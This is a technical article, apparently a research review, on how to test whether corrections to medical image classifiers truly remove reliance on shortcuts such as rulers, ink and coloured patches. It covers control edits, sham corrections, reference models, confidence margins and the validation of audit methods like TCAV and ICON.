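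The third column comes from training the uncorrected network several times with different random starts. The effect of hair rose from 0.15 to 0.24, but an uncorrected network can reach 0.30 by chance, so this increase is not evidence that reliance moved to hair.

Raw scores matter because counting flipped diagnoses can miss shortcuts when several support the same diagnosis. Alavi trained networks on images with eight inserted shortcuts and changed one at a time. A single change rarely flipped a prediction, because the other seven shortcuts outweighed it. In three of five training runs, counting flips detected none of the shortcuts, while measuring changes in the raw score detected all eight.

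All the networks should also be tested on the same images, as Rane and colleagues did when they audited ten networks trained with an artificial shortcut of increasing strength. They chose test images in which the shortcut correlated only weakly with melanoma.

### Features nobody has listed

Such a table can include only artifacts that someone has thought of. If reliance moves to an unlisted feature, such as the sharpness of a particular lens, every row may look normal. A team could use one of several methods to search for unknown features and add what it finds to the table.

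In one method, researchers generate altered images and experts identify what changed. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) describes a study led by Alex DeGrave of the University of Washington. For each of five dermatology classifiers, the researchers trained a generative model to alter lesion images until the classifier rated them as more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists then examined the altered images. Many changes involved medically meaningful features, such as atypical dark pigmentation, but some involved doubtful ones, such as the amount of hair on the surrounding skin. This method does not require a list of suspected features, but it finds only features that the generative model can alter and the dermatologists can recognise.

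Another method, used in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), searches the activations of models that process both images and text. For two of the concepts it found, the images with the strongest and weakest responses suggested that the model was responding to blue or purple skin markings, which dermatologists often use to indicate lesions for biopsy. Adding such markings to generated images of plain skin confirmed that they acted as a shortcut.

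A new shortcut may also affect only some of the images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) sorted images by the region the network's evidence appeared to come from. In five datasets, including ISIC 2019, they found several distinct patterns that a single average map would hide. Their method needs a label for the suspected attribute and relies on heatmaps, so it can suggest where to look but can't measure reliance.

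A team can also measure the total effect of the surroundings without identifying specific features in them. It keeps the lesion, swaps in the surroundings from another image, and records how much the score changes. If the score changes just as much after a correction for rulers as before, the network probably now relies on something else outside the lesion. The test misses cues that also affect the lesion's pixels, such as a colour cast or the sharpness of the lens.

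### Relocation or a shift towards the lesion?

After a correction, reliance can also move from the artifact to the lesion, as intended. Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that lesions contain enough information for this. They trained networks on the combined ISIC 2019 and 2020 datasets and hid one clinical feature at a time. EfficientNet-B3 reached an AUC of 0.967 on unaltered images, 0.961 with the lesion's border covered, 0.956 in greyscale and 0.945 when they made the lesion symmetrical. The AUC was 0.972 when they cropped or padded each image so that the lesion filled 80% of it, which removed most of the surroundings.

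They conclude that their experiments do not support the claims of bias in ISIC. But a network can use the surroundings even when the lesion alone would be enough. Cropping also may not remove a strong cue in their training data, which is the year's set an image came from. Melanomas make up 17.8% of the 2019 images and 1.8% of the 2020 images, so knowing the year alone would give an AUC of about 0.75. On 25,849 images from a hospital in Modena, where artifacts are rare, the AUC of the network trained on unaltered images fell to 0.798. Differences in patients and diagnoses could explain some of that drop, as could cues that exist only in ISIC.

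Accuracy on ISIC test images therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift. If reliance has moved to the lesion, the classifier's score should respond more to changes in the lesion, such as making it symmetrical, and less to changes in its surroundings, such as swapping them. The AUC on images from other hospitals should also stay the same or rise. If it falls, the correction may have damaged lesion features, as suppressing a concept direction sometimes does.

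Lesion size is harder to classify. Melanomas tend to be larger than moles, so size is a legitimate clinical feature. But dermoscopic images have no common scale, so a lesion's size in pixels also depends on the magnification. Bissoto and colleagues found that networks trained with the lesion covered grouped images largely by lesion size and position. A team can test whether a network relies on magnification by enlarging or shrinking the same photograph. The lesion's real size stays the same, so if the score changes by more than resampling would explain, the network is relying partly on how the picture was taken.

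## Which tests distinguish removal from hiding?

Three measurements together can separate the four possible outcomes of a correction, though no single test can: the paired image test on the corrected artifact, the same test on other artifacts, and the AUC on clean images. The paired image test measures "flips", the share of diagnoses that change when the team inserts the artifact. In this invented example, a team corrects a classifier for coloured patches, and the audit score falls from 0.90 to 0.50, the value expected without a shortcut. Four different networks could produce that score.

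| Network | Audit score | Patch flips | Ruler flips | AUC, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.90 | 60% | 10% | 0.88 |
| Removed | 0.50 | 2% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Hidden | 0.50 | 45% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Relocated | 0.50 | 2% | 40% | 0.87 |
| Generally damaged | 0.50 | 2% | 2% | 0.70 |

Inserting a patch identifies the network with hidden reliance but doesn't distinguish the other three, which each change their diagnosis in 2% of images. Inserting a ruler identifies the network with relocated reliance, because the share of diagnoses that change has risen from 10% to 40%. The AUC identifies the damaged network, which would otherwise look like the best of the four because inserting either artifact has little effect on its diagnoses. The "removed" network still responds to rulers in 10% of images, as it did before the correction, which targeted only patches.

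Real measurements are harder to interpret because an edit can disturb the network in ways unrelated to the artifact, and a correction may work only for the patches used in training. A fuller procedure therefore adds tests to check the three measurements or to detect reliance they would miss.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting and removing the artifact in both classes | Hidden reliance on that artifact | Relocated reliance, general damage |
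| Control edit of the same size and place | Changes that come from the editing | Nothing by itself: it only supplies a baseline |
| Graded edits | Responses at intermediate strengths | Variation in properties that the team did not grade |
| Unseen variants of the artifact | Corrections that work only for familiar designs | Designs that nobody has collected |
| Audit method kept out of training | Improvement limited to the tool used in training | Reliance that both tools miss |
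| Sham correction | Benefits unrelated to the artifact | Reliance that remains after a real benefit |
| Reference model trained without the artifact | Responses beyond those to an unfamiliar object | Faults that the reference model shares |
| Brief retraining | Reliance that could easily return | Whether the network relies on the artifact now |
| Images from another clinic | Dependence on local cues, general damage | The cause of a fall in performance |

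### Inserting and removing the artifact in both classes

Nauta and colleagues found that a correction can look almost complete when tested only on benign images, even though a patch still causes the classifier to miss many cancers. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) explains how an explanation penalty can produce this difference. In a network with separate scores for "benign" and "malignant", a patch can raise the benign score or lower the malignant one. The usual penalty acts on the explanation of the correct class, so on a benign image it discourages only the first effect.

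Researchers trained networks on ISIC images with an artificial patch in every benign image and in none of the malignant ones. They compared the usual penalty with an extended one that also covers the malignant score. The last four columns show accuracy.

| Training | Heatmap weight on patch | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.40 | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
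| Usual penalty | 0.08 | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Extended penalty | 0.07 | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% |

The usual penalty reduced the heatmap weight on the patch by four-fifths, but inserting a patch still lowered accuracy on cancers from 88% to 17%. The extended penalty reduced this drop to 45 percentage points, and average accuracy on images without patches was 81%, the same as for a network trained without patches. The remaining drop contradicts Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the extended penalty removed the bias. However, they did not test the network trained without patches on images with patches, so it is unclear how much of the drop an unfamiliar patch would cause in any network.

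Insertion adds a copied artifact to a real, clean image, and removal replaces a real artifact with invented skin, so the two tests can go wrong in different ways. If their results disagree, the team should inspect the edits before drawing conclusions about the network. The test images should also include lesions that score above and below the threshold.

### Control edits

A control edit shows how much of a classifier's response comes from the editing itself. In *HullProbe*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) measured this for networks that identify ship types. They replaced one part of a ship at a time, such as the front of the hull, with the same part from another ship. When the donor was a different type of ship, the swap changed whether the network gave the right answer in 18% of cases, averaged over the parts. They repeated the swaps with donors of the same type, which leave similar seams but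 don't suggest a different answer. Subtracting this control left 6%, so about two-thirds of the apparent effect came from the editing and from ordinary differences between ships of the same type.

A suitable control for a coloured patch is an ellipse of plain skin, pasted in the same place with the same outline and blending. The subtraction assumes that both edits disturb the image equally, which may not hold if a bright patch has a sharper edge than pasted skin. Mohammad and Younis checked a similar assumption by using donors whose shapes matched poorly. This made the seams worse, but their corrected estimate of the hull's share of the total effect stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

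### Graded edits

A test that compares only "no artifact" with "full artifact" misses any response that rises and then falls back to its starting level. Suppose faint ink raises a classifier's predicted probability of melanoma from 0.2 to 0.7, but dark ink brings it back to 0.2. A test comparing only images with no ink and dark ink would find no difference, yet a patient with half-faded markings could get a false alarm.

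In the skin lesion experiment described earlier, Penzel and Denzler (*Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, 2025) made patches gradually more opaque in ten melanoma images. They summarised each network's response as the average size of the change in output per step, so 0.01 means one percentage point per step. They tested four architectures, each with three kinds of training.

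| Architecture | Half the nevi had patches | No patches | Everyday photographs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.0052 | 0.00001 | 0.0008 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |

The networks trained with patches responded more than eight times as strongly as those trained on lesions without them. Accuracy on test images without patches differed by only 2 to 4 points between the two groups, so it was a much weaker warning sign. The curves also showed a response in ViT-B/16 that a count of flips could have missed. It was the only network trained with patches whose average output stayed on the melanoma side of the threshold, but its response was still 13 times that of its counterpart trained without patches.

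The summary score can be misleading without the curve, because it adds up changes in the network's output regardless of their direction or distance from the decision threshold. When Penzel and Denzler gradually darkened the fur in a photograph of a dog, a network trained on unbiased data scored 0.0099, and two networks trained to associate fur colour with species scored 0.0109 and 0.0110. Despite these similar scores, the predicted class changed only for the two biased networks.

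Half-transparent patches do not occur in clinics, so a classifier's strong response to one may have no practical importance. A better test gradually changes a property that varies in real images, such as ink density, ruler length or the width of the dark corners.

### Artifacts and audit methods kept out of the correction

A network can learn to ignore the patches in its training images and still respond to others. Mohammad and Younis provide some evidence of this. They trained networks on pictures in which one of two grafted hulls predicted the label, then corrected them by retraining the final layer on balanced data. In three such experiments, the share of answers that changed with the hull fell from 52–59% to 9–15%. With a third hull that was absent from training, the share fell only from 23% to 12%, so the correction carried over to the new hull, but less completely.

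A skin lesion team should hold back whole designs, such as one manufacturer's rulers or one colour of ink, rather than just some of the images that contain them, because designs can differ in how they affect a network. In tests by Winkler and colleagues, some scale bars greatly reduced a network's specificity, while others had no significant effect.

The audit method also needs to be separate from training. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained networks to recognise items of clothing pasted onto photographs in which a coloured square, the type of background or a colour cast also predicted the label. They used two gradient-based penalties, one for weight outside the clothing and another that favoured heatmaps shaped like the clothing.

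These penalties raised the share of heatmap weight on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. But when the shortcut no longer predicted the label, accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on images that showed only the clothing raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average.

The heatmaps improved most clearly under methods closely related to the gradient used in training. The improvements were weaker and less consistent under occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the image and observe the output. A team that penalises gradients should therefore not use another gradient method as its independent audit.

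If an unrelated method finds no reliance on the shortcut, that is still only supporting evidence, because the method may be too insensitive to detect it. In the ship experiments, results from three common heatmap methods differed by at most 0.05 between differently corrected networks, while the share of answers that changed when a part was swapped differed by 0.27.

### Sham corrections and reference models

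A correction involves extra training, and often extra constraints on the network, so it may reduce reliance for reasons unrelated to the artifact. A sham correction tests this by repeating the procedure with the information about the artifact scrambled. The team can move each mask to a random place in the image for an explanation penalty, or use a random direction for a correction based on a concept direction. If the sham reduces patch flips as much as the real correction does, the information about the artifact did not contribute to the reduction.

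*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) used such controls with language models. Its method discards the weaker components of the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights. On one dataset, this reduced the performance gap caused by a shortcut up to fivefold and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Discarding random components instead did not account for the improvement, so simplifying the weights was not enough by itself.

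A sham correction must be as strong as the real one without targeting the shortcut. In a layer with 512 activations, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.04 with any given direction, so suppressing it may do almost nothing. A fairer sham suppresses a direction along which ordinary images vary as much as they do along the one the real correction suppresses.

*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) illustrates the opposite problem. The method trains networks with maps of the image regions that people consider important. As controls, the researchers replaced these maps with random noise, inverted maps or a central blob. The blob resembled the average human map for faces, so it was a poor sham control. It would be just as unsuitable for dermoscopy, where the lesion is usually in the middle.

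A sham correction shows whether the real one had a specific effect. To judge how much reliance remains, the corrected model can be compared with a reference model that has the same architecture but was trained without the artifact. The reference model's audit score is often a better target than zero, because an audit can assign importance to an artifact the model never saw in training. Rane and colleagues audited a network that had never trained on images with an inserted microscope border. When border and melanoma were strongly correlated in the audit images, a linear probe still assigned the border up to 12% of the total importance of all the concepts.

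Patches may still affect the reference model because they are unfamiliar to it. A second reference model, trained with patches equally common in both classes, shows how well the same architecture can learn to ignore them. If the corrected network responds to patches like the first model but not the second, it has probably lost the learned shortcut. Matching the first model is not enough to make the network safe, however, because it probably still needs training examples of patches beside cancers.

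### Brief retraining

A corrected network that still encodes an artifact may start to rely on it again if later training makes the artifact useful. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that networks trained with a strong spurious correlation continued to encode the irrelevant feature even after long training. Retraining the last layer improved performance by reducing reliance on the part of the network that carried the feature, but that part can still be available afterward.

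To test for this, a team copies the corrected network and trains it for a few steps on images in which patches again predict "benign". The team repeats the paired image test after each step and puts the reference model through the same training and tests. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) used a similar procedure, called reverse fine-tuning, on artificial tasks and found that a seemingly lost ability could return even with a small learning rate.

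The comparison with the reference is needed because any network can learn a bright patch quickly. If patch flips reach 30% after 20 steps in the corrected network but only after 200 in the reference, the correction has left something behind that makes the shortcut easier to relearn. This matters if hospitals will fine-tune the classifier on their own images, but it does not show that the network relies on patches now.

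### Why test edits need a different generator

Image generators leave traces in the images they edit, such as slight smoothing or a characteristic texture. A classifier trained on these images may learn to ignore the shortcut only when those traces are present. If the same generator also makes the test images, such a classifier will pass the test but still use the shortcut in real images.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, from September 2026, describes an attempt to avoid this. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, fluid around the lungs, and made the direction of the X-ray beam a shortcut. In the most biased dataset, 81.0% of the images taken with the beam passing from back to front showed effusion, compared with 0.6% of those taken from front to back. To test a classifier, they used a generator to redraw each X-ray as if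 the beam had come from the other direction.

Across ten levels of bias, the share of predictions that changed with the view rose from 11% to 47%. The share that changed with control edits, such as small shifts and colour changes, stayed flat. The AUC on real images was between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so it did not indicate how strongly each one relied on the view.

In a separate experiment, the researchers corrected the classifiers by adding redrawn X-rays to the training data, and compared this with two ordinary ways of enlarging a dataset. These are the results at the highest level of bias:

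| Training data | Predictions changed by the view | AUC, real images | AUC, redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased images only | 59.3% | 0.703 | 0.531 |
| Rare combinations duplicated | 46.8% | 0.734 | 0.581 |
| Random crops, rotations and colours | 65.5% | 0.714 | 0.528 |
| Redrawn images added | 11.5% | 0.712 | 0.683 |

Adding redrawn images brought the share of predictions that changed with the view close to 7.0%, the rate for an uncorrected classifier trained at the lowest level of bias. Duplicating the rare combinations would have looked better judged by AUC on real images, even though nearly half of the resulting classifier's predictions still changed with the view.

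According to the appendix, one generator made the training images and another made the test images, so that a classifier could not appear robust just by agreeing with the first generator's edits. According to the main text, however, the test generator made the training images too. Even if the appendix is right, both generators are variants of the same model, RadCF, and may share flaws. In a separate check of RadCF's view changes, another classifier found the right effusion status in only about 73% of the redrawn images. Some predictions may therefore have changed because of altered signs of disease rather than the new view, although the low rate of changed predictions for the least biased classifier suggests that this effect was small.

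Keeping the sources of training and test edits separate is simpler for skin lesions. A team can train with patches pasted by one program and test with different patches and a different blending method. Photographs of the same lesion before and after a clinician applies ink are even better, because no program generates the change.

### Images from another clinic

All the edits so far require someone to suspect a particular artifact first. Images from another clinic can also reveal reliance on cues that nobody has suspected, such as a camera's colour balance.

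Passing artifact tests does not guarantee good performance on other tests. *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (Bissoto, 2024) compared ordinary and corrected networks on four outside image collections. Networks that had become robust to artifacts were not more robust in general, and their performance on outside images was uncertain.

You can't tell from outside results alone why a classifier failed, because clinics also differ in their patients and the difficulty of their cases. Comparisons between groups of images have the same problem. Bissoto cites results from the 2019 ISIC competition in which melanoma sensitivity averaged about 70% overall but 53% for melanomas with pen markings. In the training data, these markings were more common with two other diagnoses, so the ink may have shifted predictions away from melanoma. But the marked melanomas may also have been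 harder to recognise, and only a comparison of the same lesions with and without ink could separate the two explanations. Trap sets are a harsher test than ordinary outside images, but they don't isolate the cause either.

### How small an effect is small enough?

A small test can easily miss a large effect, so finding no statistically significant difference between results with and without an artifact doesn't show that the reliance has gone, though teams often conclude that it has. If a patch flips 10% of diagnoses, a test on 20 lesions has a 12% chance of finding no flips.

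A significance test can also make the opposite error by flagging a negligible effect. In the experiment with cats and dogs, changing the background had a statistically significant effect on all three networks, but the effect was tiny and changed no predictions. A significance test checks whether an effect is exactly zero, while a team correcting a shortcut needs to know whether it is small enough to tolerate.

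The team should therefore fix a margin before testing, for example that a patch may flip at most 2% of melanoma diagnoses. The correction passes only if the upper confidence limit for the flip rate is below that margin. Under this equivalence test, the correction fails if the test is too small or noisy to show that the flip rate is below the margin.

For a test with no flips, the upper limit is easy to calculate. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

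p ≈ 3/n

Nauta and colleagues had 361 malignant images suitable for inserting patches. If a correction had produced no flips in any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true flip rate would be about 0.8%. Meeting a 2% margin with no flips takes about 150 images. With 361 images, a correction could produce two flips and still meet the margin, but not three.

The common formula for a 95% confidence interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), fails when there are no flips because its width is zero. The chest X-ray study used it and reported that one generator preserved the view in 100.0% of 1,000 images, plus or minus 0.0. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3%.

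Here n is the number of independent lesions, not the number of edits. Inserting five patches into each of ten melanomas gives 50 results, but n is still ten, because a network that ignores patches in one picture of a lesion will probably ignore them in another picture of the same lesion. The limit also applies to only one trained network. If the team plans to retrain, it should test several training runs.

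Researchers who find no improvement should report the smallest change their test could have detected. Mohammad and Younis do this for six methods meant to reduce reliance on irrelevant features. None measurably lowered the hull's share of the effect on the network's answers, but the test could not detect changes smaller than about 0.04, so the results rule out only reductions of at least that size.

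The same reasoning applies to the "removed" network in the invented example, where patches flipped 2% of diagnoses. If the team tested 400 melanomas, that is eight flips, and the upper limit is about 3.6%, so the network would pass with a margin of 5% but fail with a margin of 3%. If the team tested only 50, that is one flip, and the upper limit is about 9%, so the network would fail with either margin.

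## How can the audit itself be tested?

A clean audit after a correction is informative only if the audit usually detects reliance when it exists and usually finds nothing when it doesn't. Suppose researchers correct 100 classifiers that rely on rulers in the images, and half of the corrections fail to remove that reliance. The table compares two hypothetical audits of these classifiers.

| Audit | Reliant networks flagged | Other networks flagged | Clean results | Clean results that are wrong |
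|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| B | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80 | 35 (44%) |

A clean result from audit A lowers the chance that a network still relies on rulers from 50% to 10%. A clean result from audit B lowers it only to 44%, so the team learns almost nothing from it. False alarms matter too, because an audit that flagged 40 of the 50 other networks would lead the team to reject most of its successful corrections.

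To measure these rates, a team needs classifiers whose behaviour it already knows. A positive control is a classifier that the team has trained to use a particular feature, and a working audit must detect that use. A null classifier is trained on shuffled labels, so it shows how large an audit signal can be when the classifier has not learned to diagnose.

### Planted shortcuts

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind on dog photographs and X-rays of hands and knees. They planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. To check that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many it reassigned to the shortcut's class. They called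 a network reliant if it reassigned more than 85%, and normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every shortcut and class.

They then ran both kinds of network on images with the tag and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A similarity of 1 means the two maps are identical.

| Images | Heatmap method | Reliant network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
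| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps resembled the ideal map almost as closely when the network hardly used the tag as when it relied on it. For gradients on dog photographs, the normal network scored higher. Similarity is measured over the whole image, so empty areas may raise both networks' scores, but an auditor would still struggle to tell the two kinds of network apart.

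TCAV did better with the tag and the stripes, and it raised few false alarms. But it failed to detect reliance on the blur, even when the researchers tested for blur directly. When they tested only other concepts, its scores for reliant and normal networks did not differ detectably.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier. Participants who did not know about possible shortcuts gave the classifier that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. Of those who did know, only the group with TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to explanation methods, arguing that some may reveal shortcuts that the user does not know about.

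A team that has just corrected a classifier's reliance on rulers knows what to look for, but its task is harder if the reliance has moved to a feature it has not listed.

### A check for false alarms only

In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021), Reimers, Penzel and colleagues checked a dermoscopy audit on features that a classifier has little reason to use. Their method tests whether the prediction varies with a feature among images with the same diagnosis. They counted a feature as used if at least two of three statistical tests detected such variation.

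The four features were the lesion's orientation, its symmetry about a random axis, the image's position in the ISIC archive, and the digit a handwriting classifier assigned to the lesion's outline. The audit tested each feature against 23 classifier outputs and flagged only 2 of the 92 combinations. Both involved the position in the archive and may not be false alarms, because neighbouring images often come from the same source, and sources differ in their share of melanomas.

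The audit then flagged coloured patches in 22 of the 23 outputs. This agrees with the experiments in which Nauta and colleagues inserted patches, but the check on meaningless features adds little support because those features hardly correlate with the lesion's appearance. The images with patches come largely from a study of moles in children. If those moles look more clearly benign than others, a network's predictions will correlate with patches even if it ignores them.

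Reimers and colleagues used no positive controls, arguing that nobody agrees on which features a network must use. We therefore don't know how often their audit misses shortcuts, which is the error rate that matters most when a signal disappears after a correction.

### Classifiers with known targets

A team can avoid this difficulty by training classifiers specifically to test the audit. Rahman and colleagues did so for an audit of clinical concepts. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, on ISIC 2020. Seven numbers, one for each structure on the 7-point checklist, control the image it generates. To audit a classifier, they raise one number from 0 to 1, keep the other six and the starting noise fixed, and measure the change in the classifier's raw score.

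The generator first needed a correction. Between 78.5% and 84.8% of its images had colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images, because the average colour of the starting noise carried over into the output. Adjusting the noise lowered this share to between 6.6% and 13.3%. Without the adjustment, the colour shift could have distorted the audit, since changing colour alone changed the melanoma classifiers' scores.

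Before the first run, the team decided that a positive control would pass only if its target concept produced the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of four sets of starting values. The first two controls were trained to separate the quarter of images with the highest score for a concept from the quarter with the lowest. The control for pigmentation passed, but the one for blue-whitish veil, a hazy area that can indicate melanoma, failed all four times, so the audit was invalid under the team's rule.

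The fault lay at least partly in the control. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil score of 0.5 or more. The top and bottom quarters differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in vascular structures (visible blood vessels), so the control had probably learned to detect vessels. Consistent with this, raising the vascular setting in the audit moved the control's score by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil setting. The veil setting also controlled veils poorly, which may have contributed to the failure.

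TCAV passed the same faulty control. Its example images were selected using the same veil scores as the control's labels, so both contained the same unwanted difference in vessels. A confounded control can therefore give the wrong result whether or not the audit works.

For the next controls, the team paired each image that scored high on the target concept with a low-scoring image that had the same melanoma label and similar scores on the other six concepts. The pairs differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations on the target concept and by at most 0.16 on any of the other six. Four concepts had generator settings reliable enough to test: pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression (scar-like or peppered areas where the lesion has faded). Each had four controls.

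The table compares the audit with three alternatives. Agreement is the average rank correlation between the concept effects of classifiers that differ only in their random start.

| Method | Controls whose target it found | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
| TCAV, the team's version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 |
| TCAV, standard software with default settings | 0 of 3 | 0.21 |
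| Regression on concept scores of real images | 16 of 16 | 0.98 |

The four controls for each concept learned from the same image pairs, so the 16 successes are closer to four independent ones. The audit could have passed only because the generator and the controls shared one model's errors, so a second model relabelled the images. With the new labels, the audit found the target in all 12 controls for three of the concepts. The fourth concept, the skin feature called regression, had too few image pairs to test.

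The statistical regression in the last row also has a perfect score and the best agreement, but its results for the melanoma classifiers differed from those of the generated images. The regression gave vascular structures the largest weight in all six main classifiers, while in the generated images pigmentation raised the score by 2.77 on average and vascular structures by only 0.29. Both methods could pass because matching removes most of the correlation between concepts that would mislead a method based on association. Testing such a method also requires controls in which the target occurs together with other features, as it does in real training data.

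The generated images are also an imperfect standard. Raising the pigmentation setting also changed veils, streaks and colour, and the change in colour accounted for about as much of the effect as the change in pigmentation. Side effects on other concepts hid part of the classifiers' response to vascular structures. The images measure only 128 × 128 pixels, and the melanoma classifiers separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions poorly, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.68. The team designed the matched controls after the first ones had failed, although it set the new rule before running the test.

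### Classifiers with nothing to find

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same analysis to a randomised network and comparing the results. It collects cases in which heatmaps, probes and other methods produced plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a similar case from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond.

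Rahman and colleagues first used a single null classifier. Its largest response was 2.3% of the typical largest response of the melanoma classifiers, but this figure was low partly because the null classifier's raw scores hardly varied between images. Their standard deviation was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When the team divided each response by the standard deviation of that classifier's scores, the figure rose to 47%.

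They then trained 17 more null classifiers. Across all 18, the audit's significance test reported a positive response in 13% of cases. The test treats each generated image sequence as an independent observation, so it can show that one classifier responds consistently but not that the response comes from learning the diagnosis. The rule for positive controls would also have accepted four of the null classifiers as detectors of pigmentation and one as a detector of pigment network.

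A standardised margin separated the two groups better:

margin = (effect of the target − largest other effect) / spread of raw scores on real images

For example, a control with a target effect of 6, a next-largest effect of 2 and a spread of 2.5 has a margin of 1.6. A null classifier with a target effect of 0.10, a next-largest effect of 0.08 and a spread of 0.12 also ranks the target first, but its margin is only 0.17. In the real data, every control for pigment network and vascular structures had a larger margin than all the null classifiers, as did seven of the eight controls for pigmentation. The controls for regression had margins near zero, so their earlier passes were weak evidence.

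The melanoma classifiers' response to pigmentation still stood out against this background, but less than it did in the raw scores. It averaged 1.01 times the spread, compared with 0.23 for the null classifiers, whose 95th percentile was 0.88. The team chose the margin after seeing the results, and with 18 null classifiers the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053. They also ran TCAV on only one null classifier, so TCAV's false alarm rate remains unclear.

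Passing a null test does not prove that an audit's positive findings are right. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a language-model experiment in which a test rejected all 16 null features, but removing features that passed had an effect specific to the predicted concept in only 45% of cases.

### Why a TCAV score can be stuck at 0 or 1

The structure of the networks partly explains TCAV's poor result. In ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, only averaging and a linear step follow the last convolutional layer. The raw score is w·h + b, where h is the averaged activations, so its gradient with respect to h is w for every image.

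The sensitivity along a CAV v is therefore always w·v, and the TCAV score is 1 if w·v is positive and 0 if it is negative. With w = (2, −1), a CAV of (0.60, 0.80) gives 0.40 and a TCAV score of 1. A slightly different CAV, (0.40, 0.92), gives −0.12 and a score of 0.

Such differences are common because a CAV depends on which images the auditor samples, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out. *α-TCAV* (2026) finds that the all-or-nothing count contributes large variance to the score. Auditors often average the score over many CAVs, and Rahman and colleagues used 20 per concept. At this layer, however, an average of 0.75 means only that 15 of the 20 CAVs fell on the positive side.

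A more accurate CAV, such as the difference of averages that Pahde and colleagues recommend, may give w·v a more stable sign, but a single direction still gives a score of 0 or 1. The auditor can instead report the size of w·v, or use an earlier layer, where the gradient varies between images.

This problem makes TCAV especially unsuitable for judging a correction at the last layer. If a correction reduces w·v for rulers from 5 to 0.01, the TCAV score stays at 1 and the correction seems to have failed. If it changes w·v from 0.01 to −5, the score falls from 1 to 0, although the network now relies on rulers much more strongly, but in the opposite direction.

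The structure doesn't explain every failure, because TCAV also missed the target in all four vision transformers, where a normalisation step after the last block makes the gradient depend on the image.

### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

Rane and colleagues designed ICON to consider all the labelled concepts together, so that one concept does not get credit for another that occurs with it. It works on stored activations and does not need altered images:

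1. Label a few hundred images for every known artifact and for the diagnosis, and record one layer's activations for each image.
2. Find the weighted mix of labels and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly.
3. Subtract what this pair explains and repeat until a new pair would add less than 1%.
4. For each pair, rank the labels by their weight in the mix. Give the top label all the variance it can explain, the next label whatever it adds, and so on.
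5. Add up each label's share over all the pairs. The rest of the layer's variance is the unexplained share.

Suppose an activation responds only to rulers, and the correlation between rulers and lesion size is 0.6. Size alone explains 36% of the activation's variance, so a method that scores each concept separately would give size some importance. ICON ranks the ruler first and assigns it 100% of the importance, leaving none for size.

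Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ten VGG-16 networks. They inserted a microscope border into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and trained one network at each level. They audited all ten on the same test images, in which 10% of the melanomas had the border. As the shortcut grew stronger, the border's share of the importance that ICON divided among nine artifacts and nine diagnoses rose from about 0% to 43%. This is not a share of all the variance in the output.

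Comparing layers also helped separate encoding from reliance. The early layers encoded the border in both networks, the one that never saw it in training and the one trained with it on 40% of melanomas. In the later layers, the border remained prominent only in the network trained with it.

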